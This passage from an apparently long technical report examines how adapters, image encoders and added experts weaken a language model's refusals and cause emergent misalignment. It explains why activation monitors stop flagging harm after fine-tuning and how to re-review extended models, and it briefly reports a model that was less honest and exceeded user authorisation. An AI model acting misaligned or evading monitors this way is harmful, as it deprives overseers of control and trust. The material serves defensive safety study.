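Even a much faster program would need a precise statement of what to prove. The developer wants the extended model to differ from the base model on some inputs, so the statement must specify the inputs on which they should match, and nobody can write down "ordinary English requests" as ranges of numbers. For language models, the available proofs are therefore those in earlier sections, about how engineers attach and remove a graft. These proofs hold for models of any size because they depend only on which connections exist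 and which weights are zero or frozen.

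## How added components affect safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. A model with added components can lose these behaviours even if it keeps its general abilities.

Whether a model refuses often depends on how its answer begins, for example with "I'm sorry" or "Sure". Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measure this with a margin,

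$$m = \max_{t \in R} z_t - \max_{t \in C} z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$ as the first word of the answer, $R$ is a set of tokens that begin refusals, and $C$ is a set that begin compliant answers. Suppose that for some harmful request the best refusal token scores 6.0 and the best compliant one 5.0. A graft trained on helpful answers then adds 0.2 to the first score and 1.5 to the second. The refusal score has gone up, but the margin has fallen from 1.0 to −0.3, and the model complies.

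Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples. Afterwards, the model's refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but its compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

An added component can weaken a model's refusals in three ways. It can shift the internal values (activations) that refusals depend on. It can let the model take a kind of input that safety training never covered, such as images. Or it can send text through new weights that had no safety training, such as a new expert, so that less of the output comes from the safety-trained weights.

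Refusals are vulnerable to shifts in activations because they can depend on very few directions in the residual stream. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed single directions from the residual streams of six models. In four models, removing at least one of the tested directions clearly reduced refusals of harmful requests, while removing a random direction changed little. The direction that had this effect differed between models.

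### Adapters trained on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that training on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 everyday instructions and answers, with the safety-related examples removed. To test for harmfulness, they wrote 330 harmful instructions based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5.

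Before fine-tuning, 0.3% of the model's answers got the worst grade. With weight updates after every 16 examples, full fine-tuning raised this to 23.6%, LoRA to 25.2%, and two other kinds of adapter that leave the base model frozen to 26.4% and 24.8%, so the method of training made little difference. Full fine-tuning reached only 16.1% when it updated the weights after every 128 examples, so most of its gap from the adapter runs comes from how often the weights were updated.

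Guo, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and the same harmful instructions. They first gave some copies extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training on Alpaca examples.

| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
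| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| – with 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| – with 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| – with 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| – with 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

LoRA preserved refusals much better than full fine-tuning. With 100 examples, both released models became slightly safer, but the adapter had received only about 20 updates. With 5,000 examples, Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 44.8%. A developer would hardly have noticed this from general tests, since accuracy fell only three points on MMLU and rose two and a half on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

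The full fine-tuning runs are a less useful comparison because their settings damaged the whole model. Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to random guessing, after training on 5,000. The collapse in refusals therefore doesn't show what careful fine-tuning would do.

The copies with 256 extra safety examples gave no unsafe answers at first, but after LoRA training on 5,000 examples they gave more unsafe answers than the ordinary versions. Giving no unsafe answers before an extension therefore doesn't predict how well a model's refusals will survive it. Lee, Lee and colleagues propose predicting this from the base model's activations, using a score based on how strongly each layer separates harmful from harmless prompts. In their LoRA experiments, the initially safe model with the lowest score also complied least with harmful requests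 after the longest training. They trained adapters on only seven models, so even a score with no predictive value would have at least a one in seven chance of being lowest for that model.

The measured loss of safety also depends on the test. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions, a keyword search classed 5.2% of the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model's answers as harmful, compared with 16.1% on the policy-based test. *SafeTune* (2026) confirms that the effect of harmless fine-tuning recurs across open models and LoRA settings, but argues that any single safety benchmark is an unreliable summary.

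### Emergent misalignment from very small adapters

Training on a narrow task can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the experiment that made this effect known, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general prompts, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, didn't cause this, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect.

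Turner and colleagues (2025) then built small test cases of emergent misalignment, including one with a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rank-1 case in *An Emergent Mirage*. They froze Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained a rank-1 adapter on questions about money answered with risky advice. During training they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after training began.

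A rank-1 adapter on a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 10,240 weights, less than a millionth of the parameters in a 14-billion-parameter model. Very little added capacity is therefore enough to change a model's behaviour broadly. But Rao and colleagues also multiplied this adapter's output by 256 ($\alpha = 256$, $r = 1$), compared with 2 for their rank-32 adapter.

Larger adapters don't have a consistent effect on misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) found that misaligned answers became more common as LoRA rank rose from 4 to 128, while the internal shift kept almost the same direction. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) measured how far training moved Qwen2.5 models along a direction associated with misalignment. This movement shrank as the rank rose, and full fine-tuning reversed its direction.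 The first result concerns behaviour and the second concerns activations, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they don't support a simple rule that smaller adapters are safer.

The rates also vary widely. Full fine-tuning on harmful datasets produced between 17% and 37% misaligned answers in *Trait-space Monitoring*. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, cites 4% after training on misaligned code and less than 10% for Llama and Gemma models trained on dangerous sports advice. Its own experiments used data about aesthetic and scatological preferences, with no malicious content, and still produced 5.9% and 4.5% misaligned answers. At such low rates, the result depends heavily on how often the judge flags the same model before training.

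Some models seem to resist becoming misaligned after narrow training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found this effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and reported that it was stronger in larger ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between the effect and model size among eight models, though it ran each combination of model and data only once. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after narrow training, including one whose pretraining data contained extra examples of well-behaved AI.

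A developer who tests only refusals after adding an adapter can miss emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues' models gave harmful advice in reply to harmless questions, but their answers to the harmful requests in StrongREJECT stayed largely the same.

### Image and audio encoders

An image encoder gives a language model a new kind of input, and developers often train the language model further to use it. Qi and colleagues connected Llama-2-7b-Chat to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of harmless questions and answers about pictures. The share of answers to harmful requests that received the worst harmfulness grade rose from 0% to 18.8%. The requests were in text and the image was random noise, so the image could not have made the requests look innocent.

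*How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) studied the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat during similar training. Unsafe answers to text requests became more common as training continued, even though the training data was safe. On tests that combine text and images, harmful requests succeeded 96.2% of the time. The model's other language abilities hardly changed.

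These results have two possible explanations. Training the language model may have weakened its refusals, as training on harmless text does. Or the model may still refuse harmful text requests but fail to refuse those with images, because safety training never paired images with refusals. The rise on text-only tests supports the first explanation, since those tests use no images. The much higher rate on image tests suggests that the second also contributes, but the two sets of tests contain different requests, which may account for some of the gap.

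Freezing the language model would help separate the two. In designs that turn an image into extra input tokens and add nothing inside the network, a frozen language model answers plain text as it did before, so any remaining loss would have to come from the image tokens. Flamingo's design adds blocks inside the network, so the software would also have to skip those blocks for plain text.

A new input can also make a model refuse more. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compared finished vision-language models on the same requests with and without an unrelated image. In the affected models, attaching the image raised refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 percentage points, even when the prompt told the model to ignore the image. One model refused more when the prompt only claimed there was an attachment. Since the weights were the same in both conditions, the form of the input must have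 caused the difference. However, three of the seven open models didn't become more reluctant to answer harmless requests.

How safe a model looks may therefore depend on which comparison a developer makes. A vision-language model may refuse more often with an image than without one and still refuse less often than the language model it was built from.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning suppressed refusals in audio models too, although the models could still detect harmful content internally. Guo, Chen and colleagues found something similar in text models, where the refusal signal was still present but a stronger signal overrode it.

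The usual fix is to include refusals in the training data for the new input. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* concludes that text-only safety training is not enough, so the added examples need to contain images as well as text. The model may become less useful if it learns to treat an image as a reason to refuse. A developer can check for this by asking harmless and borderline questions with and without an irrelevant picture. A large difference in refusal rates would suggest that the model has learned to react to the picture instead of the request.

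### Refusals in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a new expert's effect on refusals depends on how many parts of the network produce them. If a few experts produce most refusals, a small change in routing could remove them. Losing one expert should matter less when many parts of the network contribute.

*SAFEx* (2025) looks for individual "safety-critical" experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested how far experts alone can account for refusals. They suppressed refusals in three open models by adding a vector either to a whole layer's activations or only to the experts' outputs. Changing only the experts' outputs had, on average, 54% of the effect of changing the whole layer at the same place in the network. The share was smaller when the prompt contained safety instructions.

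Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly across the network and has no single mechanism. They also found that the signals behind refusals differ from those in the routing, so tracking which experts a harmful request goes to does not reliably show whether the model will refuse it.

Experts still account for enough of the effect that a change in routing could matter. In the earlier example, two experts had weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the first adds 3 to the refusal margin and the second subtracts 4. Their weighted total is about 1.1, so the model refuses. Adding a third expert, which has no safety training and subtracts 2, changes the weights to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The total falls to about −0.2, and the model complies.

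Whether safety improves or worsens depends on what the new expert learned. In BAR, every expert was also trained on general chat data, and the safety score rose with each expert added, even before the safety expert. Marbut and colleagues studied finished models without adding experts, so their results show where refusals are vulnerable but not how often an added expert weakens them.

### Repairing refusals and what it costs

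Developers can mix refusals into the new training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where training on Alpaca alone had raised the share of worst-graded answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. Adding 500 safety examples reduced the share to 19.7%, still far above its original level. Doubling the number to 1,000 brought no further benefit, with a share of 22.1%.

A short round of safety training after the extension seems to work better. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. In Llama models with a LoRA adapter, this safety training changed scores on three general tests by about two points at most, but one fully fine-tuned model lost 10.6 points on BoolQ. None of these tests measures whether the model refuses harmless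 requests after safety training, which is the most likely side effect of training on refusals alone.

The quick recovery suggests that the model kept most of what it needs to recognise harmful requests. Even without further training, starting each answer with a refusal phrase reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo, Chen and colleagues also report that copying the final layer's activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. This is weaker evidence for their claim that the final layer causes the loss. Only a normalisation step and the scoring matrix come after that activation, so copying it would restore most of the margin even if the change had begun in an earlier layer.

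Emergent misalignment can also appear easier to reverse than it is. Rao and colleagues misaligned a model, then trained it on about 40 examples of sound financial advice. It gave far fewer harmful answers, and a second round of risky advice didn't bring them back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. A repair may therefore change the style of the answers more than the underlying behaviour.

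Some mitigations hide harmful behaviour without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes work in which three mitigations reduced harmful answers overall, but the answers still appeared in particular contexts, including some harmless prompts. A test without those contexts would overestimate how well the mitigations had worked.

Another approach changes the adapter's weights directly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SafeLoRA, which subtracts the weights of a model without alignment training from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment training moved them. If an adapter's update points too far away from these directions, SafeLoRA replaces it with its projection onto them. This needs no data or further training. *CSULoRA* (2026) also corrects finished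 adapters, and reports far fewer successful attacks while keeping most of the gains on the new task. Both methods rely on an estimate of which directions matter for safety, and *CSULoRA* says its estimate may be noisy or mixed up with other skills.

Developers can also limit the damage by training less. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the new task before they became misaligned. Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90% of the task performance. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested several methods that protect safety during fine-tuning. All of them delayed the loss of refusals, but none stopped it as training continued. The loss was milder when models were fine-tuned on mathematics and code than on harmful data.

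An adapter can itself carry the safety training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning when the training data contained only refusals. Full fine-tuning almost eliminated unsafe answers, scoring 0.1 on one test against 6.1 for LoRA, but its knowledge score was 45.2 against LoRA's 73.3. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found a smaller gap, where the LoRA version of its safety training came within about 0.6 points of the full version in both attack success and accuracy. Low-rank modules are therefore not inherently bad for safety, because they can strengthen refusals as well as weaken them, with little compute in either case.

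### Modules that are safe on their own

The interference between modules described earlier can also affect refusals. Suppose the base model refuses a request with a margin of 1.0, one adapter lowers the margin by 0.6, and another lowers it by 0.7. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, but if their effects add up, the margin with both is −0.3 and the model complies. Averaging the two adapters would leave a margin of 0.35 in this simple case, so the result also depends on how the developer combines them.

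A safety test that records only whether the model refused can't show how close each module came to failing. Measuring that margin would help, though the modules' effects may not simply add up in a real network. None of the combination experiments described earlier, with research adapters, SkillPacks or ControlNets, tested refusals, so they don't show how often modules that are safe separately become unsafe together.

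Switching between adapters can remove a safety repair. For example, if a developer restores a model's refusals with a safety adapter, the repair is missing whenever the software replaces that adapter with one for coding. Someone may also have tampered with a third-party module so that it behaves well in tests but badly in use.

### Monitors trained on the base model

Many developers also use monitors, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag signs of trouble, such as a harmful request. A typical monitor, called a linear probe, computes

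$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

from the residual stream $h$ at one layer and raises an alarm if $s$ is positive. The developer trains $w$ and $b$ on the base model. A graft before that layer can change $h$, while the monitor keeps its old weights.

For example, suppose a monitor flags a request when the first entry of $h$ exceeds 1. In the base model, this entry is 1.5 for harmful requests and 0.5 for harmless ones. A graft then lowers it by 0.8 for all text, to 0.7 and −0.3. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the monitor no longer flags anything.

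*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of failure. During fine-tuning, the scores of harmful answers drifted across the monitor's fixed boundary until it flagged none of them, though a newly trained monitor could still have told harmful answers from harmless ones. The model was deliberately trained against the monitor, so this is a harder case than an ordinary graft.

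*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested monitors trained on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without retraining them, on 12 kinds of ordinary model update, for a total of 2,520 comparisons. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. After LoRA training, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and about 14% of the monitors were no longer usable. After quantisation alone, the AUC fell that much in only 1.9% of cases, and no monitors became unusable. Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference.

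What the monitor looks for mattered a great deal. The table covers all types of update together.

| Monitor | Typical AUC before the update | Share that fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | 0.85 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% |
| Requests to refuse or answer | 0.99 | 7.9% |

The last monitor separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that look unsafe. It still performed well even though some of the adapters retrained refusals directly, so changing a behaviour does not necessarily disable its monitor. A small drop in AUC can matter in use. For harmful requests, AUC typically fell by only 0.024, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the share the monitor caught fell by 10 percentage points.

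AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't detect the failure in the example, where every score falls by the same amount. Duan's figures may therefore underestimate how often a monitor with a fixed threshold would fail.

The updated models' activations usually still contained the information the monitors needed, and monitors retrained on them recovered about 98% of the lost AUC in a typical case. Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. It runs the same prompts through the base model and the updated one, fits a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and gives the old monitor $Ah$ instead of the new activation $h$. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, under a lenient criterion that counted recovering half of the lost AUC as a repair. With a removable graft, a developer can get the base activations by switching the graft off.

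Longer training can damage monitors more. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), monitors matched to a model that was still training fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps, and realignment again restored them. By contrast, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, and those trained on early versions of a model still had an AUC of about 0.72 to 0.77 on much later ones. These probes had a different design and were much less accurate than Duan's monitors initially were, so their stability doesn't show that safety monitors would last as long.

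Duan's updates all kept the network's shape, but other grafts change it. LLaMA Pro adds a new layer after every four, so the old layer 20 becomes layer 24, and a monitor that still reads layer 20 gets the wrong activations. In a widened residual stream, an old monitor can read only the old entries, so it misses anything the model represents only in the new ones. In a frozen model, a monitor placed before the first graft works exactly as before on the same text, but it can't detect anything the graft does.

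## Reviewing the safety of an extended model

A developer who extends a model usually has test results for the base model, such as how often it refuses harmful requests or how much it can help with a cyberattack. Before releasing the extended model, someone has to decide which results still apply and which tests to run again.

Some developers organise such results into a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A graft changes the system and often the context too, because people use a model differently once it accepts pictures.

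### Inheriting old results or repeating the tests

The best argument for reusing old safety results is that we can sometimes prove from the design that nothing relevant has changed. For example, a graft that only turns pictures into extra input tokens for a frozen language model leaves its answers to plain text unchanged. Rerunning ten thousand text prompts could reveal only a software error, which a few hundred would probably also reveal, so testers could spend the time on pictures instead. Requiring a full evaluation for every small change would also give developers a reason to delay minor repairs, including safety repairs, or to bundle many changes into one release. Bundling makes it harder to tell which change caused a problem.

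The argument for repeating the full evaluation is that nobody knows which parts of a language model each result depends on, whereas an aircraft engineer can show that new seat covers don't affect the engines. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether the model is still safe, since a rank-1 adapter can make a model broadly misaligned and an adapter trained on harmless examples can weaken its refusals. A perfect refusal score before the change is also a poor guide, as the experiments with extra safety training showed.

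Repeating the old evaluations in full can still miss a model's failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. They paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

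Reusing a safety result from the original model is therefore reasonable when the extended network's structure guarantees that the result still holds for the inputs in question, and hard to justify otherwise. The table applies this test to two ways of adding image support.

| Result for the base model | Pictures as input tokens, language model frozen | The same, plus a LoRA adapter in the language model |
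|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful text requests | Keep after a short check | Test again |
| Answers text questions correctly | Keep after a short check | Test again |
| Can't give dangerous help | Test again with pictures | Test again with text and with pictures |
| Monitor detects harmful requests | Keep for text, test for pictures | Recalibrate for both |

The third row needs new tests in either design. Developers add grafts to give a model new abilities, so evidence that the base model lacked a dangerous ability doesn't apply to the new inputs.

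### A review of an added image encoder

The following procedure combines published research and current practice, and is not an existing standard. It assumes the second design in the table. A developer has a safety-trained text model and a monitor that reads its activations at one layer. She attaches a pretrained image encoder and a small connecting network that turns each picture into tokens, and she adds a LoRA adapter to the language model's layers. She freezes the base model and the encoder, then trains the connecting network and the adapter on questions about pictures.

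She begins by recording what she added and which weights changed. Before and after training, she computes a checksum for every weight matrix, a short code that almost certainly changes if any number in the matrix does. Only the checksums of the connecting network and the adapter should change. If the checksum of a normalisation weight changes too, someone left that weight trainable by mistake, and switching off the graft will not restore the base model. The record should also list the origin of the encoder, the training data and any change to the surrounding software, such as new standard instructions. She can't tell from the record how the new weights affect behaviour, since harmless and harmful training data change the same matrices.

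Before training, she also runs the base and extended models on the same text prompts and compares their scores. They should match apart from rounding, because the adapter starts with a zero matrix. A mismatch means a mistake in the construction, such as a wrong scaling factor. The scores would also match if the software never connected the adapter, so she temporarily replaces the zeros with random numbers and checks that the scores change. The comparison can't cover pictures, because the base model doesn't accept them, and it doesn't show how the model behaves after training.

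#### Comparing the model with the graft on, off and removed

After training, she gives the same harmful requests to the model in several configurations. Each row of the table changes one thing.

| Model | Input | What a difference from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, graft removed | Text | – |
| Extended model, graft off | Text | A base weight changed, or the switch doesn't work properly |
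| Extended model, graft on | Text | The adapter affects how the model handles text |
| Extended model, graft on | Text and an unrelated picture | The model reacts to the presence of a picture |
| Extended model, graft on | The request written inside a picture | The model treats requests in pictures differently |

Suppose the model refuses 980, 980, 950, 955 and 700 of 1,000 requests in these five conditions. The switch seems to work, and the adapter has reduced text refusals by 30. Requests inside pictures are a much larger problem, and more safety training on text alone would probably not solve it. This comparison helps to distinguish weakened refusals from refusals that never extended to the new input.

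The comparison can still miss requests in which neither part looks harmful alone, such as a photograph of a dangerous device with the question "How do I build this?" Testers have to write such combinations specially. The comparison also misses failures that appear only late in a long conversation.

#### Testing behaviour and new capabilities

The developer then tests a wider range of old behaviour and compares the original and extended models question by question, because the average score can stay the same even if the extended model fails questions the original answered correctly. Her refusal tests include harmless requests that look harmful, because without them a model that refused every request with a picture would seem very safe.

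Tests for dangerous capabilities need to make full use of the new component. A model extended with vision may score the same as before on a text-only hacking test, yet be able to operate software from screenshots. To measure what the component adds, the developer can give the base model a written description of each picture. If the base model solves 20% of laboratory problems from descriptions and the extended model solves 45% from photographs, the old capability result no longer applies. Testers also need full-resolution pictures, well-chosen prompts and the tools that users will have. Where possible, they should test a version that doesn't refuse, because a refusal can hide an ability that someone later unlocks.

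These tests catch losses and new abilities that the testers thought to look for. They can miss rare failures, as the earlier calculation of failure rates showed, and failures in unfamiliar uses. In its July post, OpenAI recommends that evaluations use tasks similar in kind and length to those in real deployment. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests and blocking further progress if the rate passes a set threshold.

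#### Recalibrating the monitor

Companies already rely on monitors like the one in this example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces, and estimates that the system adds 20% to the computation it monitors. If a graft shifts the activations, the classifiers may miss real problems or raise so many false alarms that investigators can't respond in time.

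The developer therefore tests her monitor on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, checks how many harmful ones it catches, and adjusts its threshold or retrains it. For text, she can also use Duan's repair, which maps the new activations back to the old ones, because both models can process the same prompts. The repair doesn't work for pictures, since the base model never produced activations for them, so she needs labelled pictures instead. Recalibration can reveal that a monitor has stopped working on known types of harm, but not that it fails on types missing from the labelled examples.

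#### Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

Testing before release can't reproduce everything users will do, so the developer gives the extended model first to her own staff, then to a small outside group, and finally to everyone. She decides beforehand which failures would stop the rollout. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar sequence, in which the company's models move from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to external users, and each move requires a safety review.

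Staged release catches problems that arise in ordinary use, as in OpenAI's July case. It is worse at catching rare ones, which may not occur while only a few people use the model. Some later users will also try to make the model misbehave, which early users may not have done.

Finally, the developer needs a tested way back to the base model. She practises switching off the added components on a working copy of the service, which includes clearing the stored keys and values from earlier tokens and restoring the monitor's old settings. If she doesn't restore those settings, the monitor will apply the extended model's threshold to the base model's activations. Practising on a copy shows whether a switch that works in the laboratory also works in the full service, and whether other software breaks when pictures are no longer available.

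Being able to switch off an added component limits how long a failure lasts, but it can't undo harm that has already happened. If the developer has published the weights, she can't recall other people's copies. Switching off the component also removes any later safety repair stored in it, so the base model has to be acceptable on its own.

### Small changes that add up

Suppose a developer allows each update to lower the refusal rate by at most one percentage point compared with the previous version. The base model refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each of ten updates lowers the rate by 0.8 points. Every update passes, yet the last version refuses only 91%.

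If $r_i$ is the refusal rate after update $i$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed per update, the rule guarantees only that

$$|r_n - r_0| \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i - r_{i-1}| \le n\,\varepsilon.$$

The total permitted fall in the refusal rate therefore grows with every update. Sampling noise makes each step harder to detect. With 1,000 fresh test requests for each version, the difference between the first two refusal rates has a standard error of about 0.53 points, so a fall of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The eight-point fall over ten updates, however, is more than eight times its standard error.

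The developer can catch this drift by also comparing each version with a fixed early one that went through the full evaluation. If the limit on the total fall is two points, the third update fails, because the rate is then 2.4 points below the original. Comparing with the previous version still helps to find which update caused a sudden loss. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of such a case from September 2026. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was less honest about its actions and more likely to exceed what the user had authorised, and OpenAI decided not to release it.

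A fixed reference needs some maintenance. A text-only model can't be the reference for answers about pictures, so those tests need the first fully evaluated version that accepts pictures as their reference. When developers change some behaviour on purpose, for example by letting a model answer more medical questions, they can record the decision and update only the expected answers to those questions. Replacing the whole reference with the latest version would erase the evidence of unintended drift. Developers also have to keep the old weights and the software that runs them, especially if they merge each adapter into the base model.

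Some added components keep changing after the review. In Titans, a design from Google Research, a small memory module updates its own weights during use while the core model stays frozen. The version that a reviewer tested exists only until the next update, so one review before release would not be enough. A developer could test saved copies at regular intervals, limit the module's influence or reset it.

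### Rules in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, the finished products, rather than for the models inside them. Under Article 3(23), a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect whether the system meets those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Adding an image encoder to a hiring tool that reads CVs, so that it can judge video interviews, would probably be a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count.

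General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duties depend on who extends the model.

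If the original provider extends its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, even if the extension happens after release. The provider generally has to keep its technical documentation up to date. If the model has systemic risk, the provider also has to assess and reduce that risk continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP).

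A small extension can take a model past that threshold. If the original training used $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, an extension trained with 5% as much compute brings the total to about $1.02 \times 10^{25}$, and the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. Whether a model this close to the threshold counts as crossing it may depend on how the provider estimates compute, because the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error.

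A company that extends another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that exceeds this threshold has to document only the modification and its data, unless the original model had systemic risk. If it did, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

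### A graft that uses 5% of the original compute

Suppose that a company extends a model with 8 billion parameters that its provider trained on 15 trillion tokens. The guidelines use the approximation that training compute is six times the number of parameters $P$ times the number of tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6PD = 6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}.$$

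The threshold is a third of the original compute, or $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. A graft trained with 5% of the original compute uses $3.6 \times 10^{22}$, less than a sixth of the threshold. The calculation doesn't include behaviour, so the result is the same whether the graft learns to describe photographs or to help users build weapons.

Much smaller additions can affect safety. The LoRA training that weakened Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals used only 5,000 harmless examples. At a generous 1,000 tokens per example, one pass through them is 5 million tokens, less than a millionth of the 15 trillion in this calculation.

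The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data requires more compute in a larger model. It expects modifications that reach the threshold to change a model significantly, and acknowledges that few current ones do. The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid imposing a provider's duties on everyone who trains an adapter, but the evidence on adapters shows that compute is a poor measure of whether a model needs new safety tests.

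Because the threshold is "indicative", a company whose 5% graft gave a model a dangerous new capability might still become its provider. The underlying criterion is a significant change, and the Commission calls for case-by-case assessment. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible, stating that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

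If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model without systemic risk also changes, to a third of $10^{23}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The 5% graft in this example exceeds that. The same extension can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on what the original provider disclosed.

Seven successive grafts that each use 5% of the original compute use 35% in total, slightly more than a third. The guidelines' section on modifiers refers to "the modification" and gives no rule for adding up several. If each graft counts separately, their total can exceed the compute threshold without any single graft reaching it. A test that compares a model only with its previous version has the same weakness, because it can miss a large change made in small steps.

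The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they meet their obligations, ties safety reviews more directly to risk. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk. An image encoder that let a model operate software from screenshots could therefore require a revision, no matter how little compute its training used.

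### Rules in the United States

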